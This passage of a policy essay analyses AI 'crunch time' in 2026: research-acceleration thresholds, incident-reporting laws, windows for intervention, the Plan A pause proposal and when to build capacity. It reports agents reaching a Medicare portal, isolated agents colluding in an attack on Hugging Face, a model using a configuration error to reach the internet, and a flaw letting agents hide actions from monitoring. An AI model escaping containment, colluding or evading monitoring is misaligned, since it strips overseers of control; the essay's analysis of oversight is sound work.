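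Companies already publish some of this. OpenAI gives success rates for research tasks and thinks the law should require AI laboratories to track and report signs of self-improvement. Anthropic publishes estimates of how much research Claude leads and of its overall acceleration. But the companies choose their own measures and dates, which makes it hard to compare companies or to notice when one quietly drops a measure.

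California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new models when they release them. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

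These laws cover part of Cotra's last item, serious misbehaviour, but neither requires a company to publish how fast its research is going. SB 53's definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. Doubling the speed of research would not in itself count. Where nobody has been hurt, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

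One case suggests how long outsiders might wait even for news of an incident. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the government on 10 September. Depending on the exact days, the government found out 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew. If Cotra's crunch time lasted six months, a delay of 72 to 101 days would take up between two-fifths and just over half of it.

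A legal deadline of fifteen days, or even 72 hours, would have removed only part of that delay, because it starts when the company discovers the problem. Shortening the time before discovery would require companies to monitor their agents more closely, and someone would have to check that they did.

### How Anthropic's own threshold worked

Anthropic had already defined a dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

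This threshold is unusually precise, but it still gave no clear signal. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public wording was accurate but gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to doubling its speed.

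METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, outsiders found out 113 days later. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion. It objected that the company relied on a small staff survey and overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

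In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do about them.

The filings were part of Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distrusts this timing because stories about an intelligence explosion help to sell AI companies and nobody can check the redacted evidence. The concern is fair, but a company that tells investors it has crossed its own danger line also invites restrictions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder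 Sam McCandlish replies that the redactions do make METR's work harder to check, but that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

McCandlish's point applies more to the methods behind the acceleration than to its size. Anthropic could keep its training techniques secret and still publish a single number every three months, along with METR's opinion of it.

### Whether crunch time has already begun

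In April 2026, Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, wrote that "crunch time is arguably here now". He mentioned Cotra's underestimate of AI's progress and the new Mythos model, which had reportedly found serious security flaws in every major operating system. By November, some people were saying without qualification that crunch time had arrived. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) puts the world in the early-to-middle stages of runaway self-improvement.

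Others think the important step is still ahead. A paper published by 22 researchers on 28 September includes some tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI still mostly assists them, but METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

Google's leaders sound closer to Linch's view. The personal blog post *2027*, by The Random Archivist, says that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also says that OpenAI gave a model its "High" rating for self-improvement in November.

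Much of this disagreement arises because people don't agree on what marks the start of crunch time. If it starts when AI has automated AI research, it hasn't begun, because people still direct the work and make the most important contributions. If it starts when AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress, it may have begun at Anthropic by July. If Hadshar's broader definition is right, measuring research speed can't settle whether crunch time has begun, because the most important decisions may be political.

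Even if people agree on a definition, they could spend a long time near even odds on whether the period has begun. Someone who starts at 50% and thinks METR's result is twice as likely if the period has begun as if it hasn't should move to 67%. If they then find Ord's objection about as strong in the other direction, they should return to about 50%. New evidence keeps arriving, but most of it has more than one interpretation, and the clearest evidence is secret. This is similar to Hadshar's case, in which the probability hovers at 48% indefinitely.

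People who can't get beyond 50% confidence that the critical period has begun can still justify some precautions. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the period has begun is worth taking at any probability above 10%. Waiting for near-certainty makes sense only for actions that would be very costly if they turned out to be unnecessary.

### What a usable trigger would have to contain

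Anthropic's threshold is a good starting point because it specifies an amount of acceleration and a cause. A more useful trigger would also specify the index and the period of comparison in advance. Otherwise people can argue afterwards about whether the acceleration was 1.4 or 1.9, as they are doing now. The index would have to include internal models and tasks hard enough that the best systems still fail many of them.

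An evaluator with access to the company's data should take the measurement on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and publish the result within a few days. Anthropic gave METR access by invitation and could decide not to invite it again. An evaluator would also need to see what share of work AI does without human review, because that share might rise before test scores change.

The trigger must also specify how to handle uncertainty. METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rule triggered when the central estimate reached two would not have applied, but one triggered when the interval included two would have. A rule that required the whole interval to be above two would probably not apply until the central estimate reached about 2.5. It makes sense to use the most sensitive rule for steps that cause little disruption, such as telling the government and measuring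 more often, and a stricter one for stopping a training run.

Each of these steps has to be written down beforehand, because a threshold loses much of its benefit if people only decide what it means after it has been passed. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic had planned to tighten security and monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reached its threshold, but when the company announced that it had crossed the threshold, it didn't commit to anything specific.

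The period over which the evaluator averages also matters. Suppose progress runs at its old rate for nine months and then at four times that rate for three. The average for the year is only 1.75 times the old rate, so an evaluator checking annual data for a doubling would miss the fourfold acceleration. Averaging over three months would catch it but would cause more false alarms, because the release of one good model can make a quarter look exceptional.

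## Whether the chances to intervene will stay open

A trigger is useful only during a window for intervention, a period when a particular kind of action is possible and can still make a difference. People who say "the window is closing" on AI often don't say which window they mean. That matters because an engineer choosing a training method and a senator drafting a bill have different deadlines.

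### Five kinds of window

Technical choices about AI systems are easiest to change while developers are still designing the systems. For example, models can reason in text that people can read, or in "neuralese", internal signals that have no readable form. Rejecting neuralese is fairly easy before a company has reorganised its training around it, but much harder once customers and other software depend on the result. The chance to change course may return when developers replace their whole approach. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo thinks this could happen several times on the way to superintelligence, though a company in a hurry may not stop to reconsider each time.

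Outsiders gain access to the best models when a company releases them, and lose it if the company withholds them, limits what they will do or charges more than outsiders can pay. The company could reverse any of these decisions within hours, but outsiders cannot force it to.

Public and political attention usually follows an event that everyone can see and fades as people get used to the news, though another event can bring it back. Binding rules need attention, a drafted text and enough votes at the same time. Once passed, a law outlasts the alarm that produced it. But a bill that narrowly fails to pass before a legislative session ends may have to wait a year or more, and the majority may have changed by then.

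The last window is human influence in general. While people still run governments, companies and armies, they can correct many of the mistakes they make in the other four areas. If AI systems, or a few people who controlled them, became powerful enough to ignore everyone else, the other windows would close too and might not reopen.

### Less time to decide

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of technological change squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not have been able to think any faster, so it would have been as if technology moved at its usual speed while they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a new Congress would see twenty years of technological change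 before the next election.

Leaving the hardest problems to a well-behaved superintelligence won't help with problems that arrive before it does, possibly including new kinds of weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some solutions are available only early on. For example, two countries that each see an even chance of building superintelligence first might both agree to share its benefits, because each risks ending up with nothing. Once one of them is a month from success, it has much less reason to agree.

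The same logic applies to concentrated power more generally. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the best AI spread across many parties. Arranging this before anyone has a decisive lead is far easier than persuading the leader to give one up. Early precedents can also be hard to change, because whoever benefits from them will defend them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to start now on the rights of digital beings and on property claims in space.

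"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that the total research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches that of human researchers, whose own effort grows by about 4% a year. At that rate, the human share would fall from half to about 4% after one year and to less than 0.2% after two. People could still own the AI systems and direct their work, so their influence could be greater than their share of the research. But anyone whose influence comes from doing research would lose most of it within a year.

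### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a coup or even a particularly bad decision. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and the fighting, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

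The losses could also reinforce one another. People who have lost their economic importance have less political power to demand a share of the wealth, and AI systems may also produce more of the culture that shapes their opinions. This could happen gradually, without any single step seeming like the time to object.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they do little paid work but politicians still court their votes. However, their votes count only because officials, police and soldiers respect election results. A ruler who wants to ignore an election still needs thousands of those people to cooperate, and capable AI could remove that protection.

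This makes the fifth window hard to monitor, because nobody could name the day a population became too unimportant to bargain with, as they could the day a company dropped a safety commitment. It also weakens the case for waiting, since people might keep many formal powers long after using them stopped making much difference.

### Whether competition has to close windows

Companies and countries often say they can't hold back because a rival would overtake them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote his essay on restraint in a personal capacity, thinks people overstate how bad these incentives are. He argues that rushing ahead with AI may be the better choice only if the other side rushes too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

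In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back, in which case neither side dominates afterwards. Suppose the country values a future under its own leadership at 100 points, one under its rival's at 50, a shared one at 75 and extinction at zero.

| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
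| Country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| Country holds back | 20 | 67.5 |

The country should rush if it expects its rival to rush, and otherwise hold back. With these extinction risks, mutual restraint stays the better choice unless the country values a future under its rival's leadership at less than about 11 points. So a government that announces its rival will certainly cheat may help cause the race it fears.

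The result depends on both sides believing the danger is real. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is zero will rush, because it values winning at 100 points and sharing at 75. Carlsmith accepts this and claims only that no one should assume from the start that cooperation is hopeless.

### Access to the best models

Cotra worries that leading companies may stop selling their best models or charge more than outsiders can afford. Either would hinder her plan to spend large sums on AI labour for protective work.

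The releases of 2026 partly support her view. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. However, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserves the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

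These cases look more like caution than hoarding, and with Astra most of the restriction was brief. OpenAI decided in August to end access for Cursor, a maker of programming tools, after SpaceX bought it, which is a better example of a company shutting out a competitor. Together, these cases show that companies will restrict access for both safety and commercial reasons, but not that they are keeping back their best models for their own research or that prices have risen beyond what outsiders can pay.

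The faster progress is, the further behind a delay leaves outsiders. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a six-month wait now leaves outsiders as far behind as a year's wait used to. Safety restrictions could be a particular problem for defenders, because they need the abilities that a company has most reason to withhold, such as finding security flaws.

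Kokotajlo suggests one rule that might help. Governments could limit how much computing power AI companies use for their own research, for instance by requiring them to use 80% of it to serve customers. This would slow research and leave the companies with a lot of capacity that they could use only by selling it, but it wouldn't force them to sell their newest model.

### How windows reopen

The case for optimism is that events can make people consider ideas they would have dismissed a few months earlier. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future.

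Visible progress doesn't always have this effect. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York at which seven or eight of the ten participants thought AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Yet eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked why, several said "AGI" had meant something milder to them. She thinks people who believe AGI already exists, and see that little has changed, may conclude that the next step won't matter much either.

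An attack or an accident is harder to explain away, but it can lead people to fix only the fault that caused it.

### The events of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its voluntary pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

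Then, from 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The AI employees' statement on slowing down, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, came out the same month.

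Legislation already under way went ahead regardless. On 27 July, an EU law delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems came into force, six days before the first of those requirements would have applied. They now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

The companies reacted faster. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. One part of the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

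On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, the one step a company can take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Eight days later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again.

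At the end of September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September, the White House unveiled an industry accord and an executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary, but the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

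### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced the restart three weeks later. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

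A pause that ends when the repairs are finished hasn't necessarily failed, but outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of the repairs. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

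Public attention lasted longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. In the midterm elections on 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, that figure may include people who voted to keep electricity bills down and have no opinion about superintelligence.

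Congress may not make good use of the opening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own areas of responsibility. Any law will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. With 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, overriding a veto would take up to 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

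The US has discussed AI safety measures with China while opposing global regulation. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let the countries compare ways of testing models before release and warn each other directly of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi had agreed on the warning system in September. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said after the meeting that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But at the summit, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates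 'AI For All'* (2026).

On 3 December, officials and the companies that had signed the White House accord finally set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, 93 days after signing. Each would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

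| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pledge to pause | None | Dropped in February |
| OpenAI's August pause | None | Over by 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | None | Over on 1 October |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | None | Under way, for at least six weeks |
| White House accord | None | First deadline on 31 December |
| US–China dialogue | Agreement to talk and to give warnings | Another leaders' meeting expected in December |
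| EU duties for high-risk systems | Binding once they apply | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The binding measures in the table all began before the Hugging Face attack. The measures that followed the attack came within weeks, but a company or a president can abandon any of them just as quickly. This pattern fits the midgame view that chances to intervene come in bursts. It also suggests that a burst of attention produces mainly voluntary promises unless a bill is already pending.

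One year is weak evidence, and the lack of a new federal law after less than five months proves very little. The new Congress, which meets in January, will be a better test of whether attention lasts long enough to produce binding rules.

### Laws that keep other laws out

Passing a law can also remove later chances to intervene. The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In its original form, it would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. A weak federal law that blocks state rules in this way could leave the public with less protection than no federal law, because states could not strengthen it.

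On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rule a minimum instead of a limit, so states could keep any rule that protected people more. She hasn't published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it isn't yet clear who would decide which rule is more protective.

The technology industry wants a single national standard, and it has a decent argument, since small companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. But freezing state law for a fixed time is risky when the technology is changing quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state laws in a proposed federal bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length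 of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years.

A federal minimum standard would let states keep passing stricter laws while Congress decides what to do. That seems clearly better than a freeze on state laws if the aim is to be able to respond to surprises. States may well pass such laws. Democrats flipped six governorships in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers.

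### Buying time now or later

Slowing AI development can keep several chances to intervene open for longer, but people disagree about when to do it. The usual argument for waiting is that extra time is more useful late in AI development, when researchers have better models to study and to help them. But the field will be more crowded by then, so one more person may add less. Training people and founding organisations also take a long time, so extra time helps these efforts most if it comes early.

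Intervening now usually doesn't prevent people from intervening later. A law that slows dangerous AI this year would probably make a similar law easier to pass in five years, because the officials and the precedent would already exist. The clear exception is a company's lead over its competitors, which it can use only once. Carlsmith calls using it up "burning a lead". If a company is six months ahead and pauses for four, it has two months left for a later emergency.

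Suppose that a month of delay near the end is worth three months of delay now. Saving the four months would then be worthwhile if the company had better than a one in three chance of still being that far ahead when it needed them. That condition is hard to meet when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Under Anthropic's new policy, it won't pause without a significant lead, so it may never pause for long.

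The way a government slows AI also affects whether the leading companies keep their lead. A temporary ban on very large training runs would hold back only those companies and let the others catch up. Making chips more expensive would slow everyone by roughly the same amount and preserve the lead.

Carlsmith adds a form of restraint that doesn't depend on having a lead. A company can drop out of the race and publish safety research that the others can use. The companies still racing would remain as dangerous as before, though the research might teach them a little about safety. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, since solving this kind of coordination problem is part of a government's job. He thinks the international problem is harder, because no government has that job between countries, and a world government strong enough to do it would itself be dangerous.

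His most useful suggestion is to treat preparing the means to slow AI as a separate decision from using them. People who disagree about whether to slow AI this year can still agree to develop ways of checking what a data centre is doing, for example. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that such technology would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. To have the technology ready by then, developers would have to start work between now and the end of 2027.

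### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for using those brakes is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States makes only good decisions while every other country behaves as expected. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of in the next few years.

The plan starts with a deal between the US and China that doesn't require either to trust the other. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because very few companies design or make them. They trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous power use of data centres, and move them to licensed sites that each side can inspect. The team expects to find about 98.5% of existing chips.

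Both countries then raise a common limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts, and spend most of a decade using them to work on alignment and much else. Because nobody assumes the systems are fully trustworthy, inspectors rely mainly on keeping them inside data centres they can't escape. Kokotajlo summarises the plan in four principles: buying time, making AI research public, spreading the technology widely, and making the progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

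*Introducing Plan A* argues against going as slowly as possible, because a pause would only work for a limited time. Arms treaties tend to fall apart after a few decades at most, and the paper notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project might also reach superintelligence after a decade or more using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. And as algorithms improve, a dangerous system may eventually need so little hardware that no inspection regime could find it. People therefore have to finish the safety work before the pause fails.

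Even if the plan succeeds, people would lose some of their influence. By the later 2030s, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs, and the rest live partly on a dividend from AI's output. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a similar situation. The plan relies on wide ownership of AI and trustworthy AI advisers to keep governments responsive. Around 2040, people also deliberately give aligned AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. If the systems turned out not to be aligned, people would find it very hard to take that power back.

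Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that Plan A or something similar happens at 5–20%, based on judgement rather than calculation. The talks in Shenzhen fell far short of joint inspection of data centres, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing arguments over chip exports. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects US regulation to slow China anyway, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

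### The danger of a pause that breaks down

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* accepts that AI will have to slow down at some point, but objects that Plan A would stop software progress at the edge of an intelligence explosion while companies go on adding chips. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would run on far more chips than it would have without the pause.

Forethought takes from the AI Futures Project the estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

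speed-up = 5ⁿ, when computing power has grown 10ⁿ-fold

Computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is less certain because it extends a rule of thumb across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, and some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. But even if the 2040 explosion were ten times slower than the rule implies, it would be over in about a week.

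Banned software would build up too. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, even those they weren't allowed to use, so a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also have the means to try.

Plan A proposes to deter the US and China from cheating by letting each disable the other's data centres. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other government to keep running. If either side cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

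Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating within days, or act before the cheat copied the system elsewhere. Its biggest doubt is whether governments would be willing to strike. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when both sides are afraid to strike, this plan works only if each side is prepared to strike and lose its own data centres in return. By 2040, a strike might also have to destroy factories and robots, and with them most of the economy. If a president hesitated for a few days, it might be too late to act.

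One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions.

The more dangerous AI is without a deal, the less this objection matters. If an unrestrained intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a pause that makes a later one faster does little extra harm. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion without a pause, a failed pause could make things much worse.

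Forethought would instead start by stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. It admits that this has drawbacks, since large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that use neuralese, and new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Its main argument is that this order keeps more options open. Governments can allow more chips later if improving the software turns out to be too dangerous, but if they start with chips and then decide there are too many, they will have to persuade people to destroy some of the most valuable equipment in the world.

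This is a good argument, but it overstates how reversible software is. Nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked, whereas inspectors can find and dismantle a data centre. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, which would be of little use to a small secret project. Researchers don't yet know whether they can find enough of these methods, and the answer would help determine which path leaves more chances to intervene.

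## When a person should stop building capacity and start using it

Someone who hopes to use any of these chances has to decide how long to prepare. Each extra year of training makes the later years of work more useful but leaves fewer of them. Ord (2014) set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. At the time, a survey he cited put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away.

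### Reasons to work earlier or later

Ord's reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one way of making AI safe may learn that it was the wrong approach, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. He thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be closer to the danger.

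Other considerations favour starting early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early prevents more wasted effort. Training is also worth more early, because a person has longer to use it. Money and the number of people working on the problem can grow too. Ord thought savings might pay for twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting might lead other people to give a hundred hours later. Some research also has to happen in a fixed order, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Ord was least sure how much this need for sequence mattered, since the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

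He concluded that people should first build up resources that would be useful whatever the danger turned out to be, such as money, political influence and supporters, and leave most direct work until later. He recommended this emphasis for about a decade, which put the switch to direct work in about 2024.

Ord later added a reason, which he credits to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, to do some direct work early. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, the field is growing, and each extra year of work adds less than the one before. Suppose that researchers will have put in 1,000 years of work if the danger comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and that the benefit of one more year is inversely proportional to that total. An extra year then helps ten times as much in the early case. Even if the chance of early arrival is one in five, work aimed at it is worth two and a half times as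 much as work aimed at late arrival.

Direct work can also build capacity. An early reply to Ord pointed out that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. People's later careers give this some support. In about 2016, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote a short call for people to work on AI. He told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that those who took that advice now often hold senior positions in safety teams, charities and governments. Todd kept building the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he almost wishes he had followed his own advice.

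In January 2026, one reader looking back at Ord's essay drew a different lesson from the decade, arguing that the field should have put more into growth and less into research because it still lacked the talent and power that such large problems demand. Both views rely on guesses about what would have happened if the field had divided its effort differently.

### How long outreach takes to pay off

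Recruiting has some of the longest lead times of any work on AI safety. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagines someone who starts a local group. It takes two years to develop a good programme and two more to expand it, and the group then runs for five years. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing research. A group founded when he wrote would therefore reach its full effect after nineteen years, in 2041. Recruiters might need to act many years before crunch time for the research itself.

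The nineteen-year figure is slightly misleading, because some of the benefit would come much sooner. A student who joined in the first year could be doing useful research by about 2028. That is still a long wait, and one critic replied that if powerful AI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates wouldn't matter at all. On that view, the critical time for student outreach had already passed, although there might still be time to talk to officials, executives and established researchers.

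Another reply questioned the five years of training, since many of the best safety researchers seemed to have produced good work almost immediately or after about a year. Even if that were true of everyone, it would cut Leong's total only to fifteen years, because most of his delay comes from building and running the group.

Someone who starts such a group at the end of 2026 is mainly betting that powerful AI will take a while, which can still be a good bet. Forethought considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027 than if it does so by 2035 or 2045, but it also warns that postponing all the work aimed at the later dates would lose some of the benefit.

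### An illustration with invented numbers

A small calculation, using only invented numbers, illustrates how the best length of training depends on when the important decisions come.

A person has six years. She trains for the first *k* years, producing nothing, and works for the rest. Without training, her output is 1 a year, and each year of training raises that yearly output by 0.5. Each year has a weight, which is how much a given amount of work done that year matters.

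total value = (1 + 0.5*k*) × (sum of the weights of the years she works)

Suppose first that the weights rise gradually from year to year: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. With no training, she produces 1 a year, for a weighted total of 21. With three years of training, she produces 2.5 a year in the years weighted 4, 5 and 6. Her total is 2.5 × 15 = 37.5, which is the best she can do. A fourth year of training would raise her output to 3 a year but leave only the years weighted 5 and 6, for a total of 3 × 11 = 33.

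Now suppose everyone knows a sudden peak is coming in the last year, and the weights are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 16. They still add up to 21, but she should train for five years and work only in the sixth, for a total of 3.5 × 16 = 56.

If the window is closing, the weights are instead 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. One year of training gives 1.5 × 15 = 22.5, which is the best choice but only slightly better than the 21 she would get by starting work immediately.

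In the last case, she knows that a peak with a weight of 16 is coming but not when. It is equally likely to fall in year 2, 4 or 6. Every year before it has a weight of 1, and every year after it has a weight of 0, because the matter is settled. If she trains for three years, she gets:

- nothing if the peak comes in year 2, because she is still training;
- 2.5 × 16 = 40 if it comes in year 4;
- 2.5 × (1 + 1 + 16) = 45 if it comes in year 6.

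The average is 28.3. If she trains for one year, she gets 1.5 × 16 = 24, 1.5 × 18 = 27 or 1.5 × 20 = 30, and the average is 27.

| Years of training | Output a year | Gradual rise | Known peak in year 6 | Closing window | Peak in year 2, 4 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 30 | **22.5** | 27 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 38 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 2.5 | **37.5** | 45 | 15 | **28.3** |
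| 4 | 3 | 33 | 51 | 9 | 17 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 21 | **56** | 3.5 | 18.7 |

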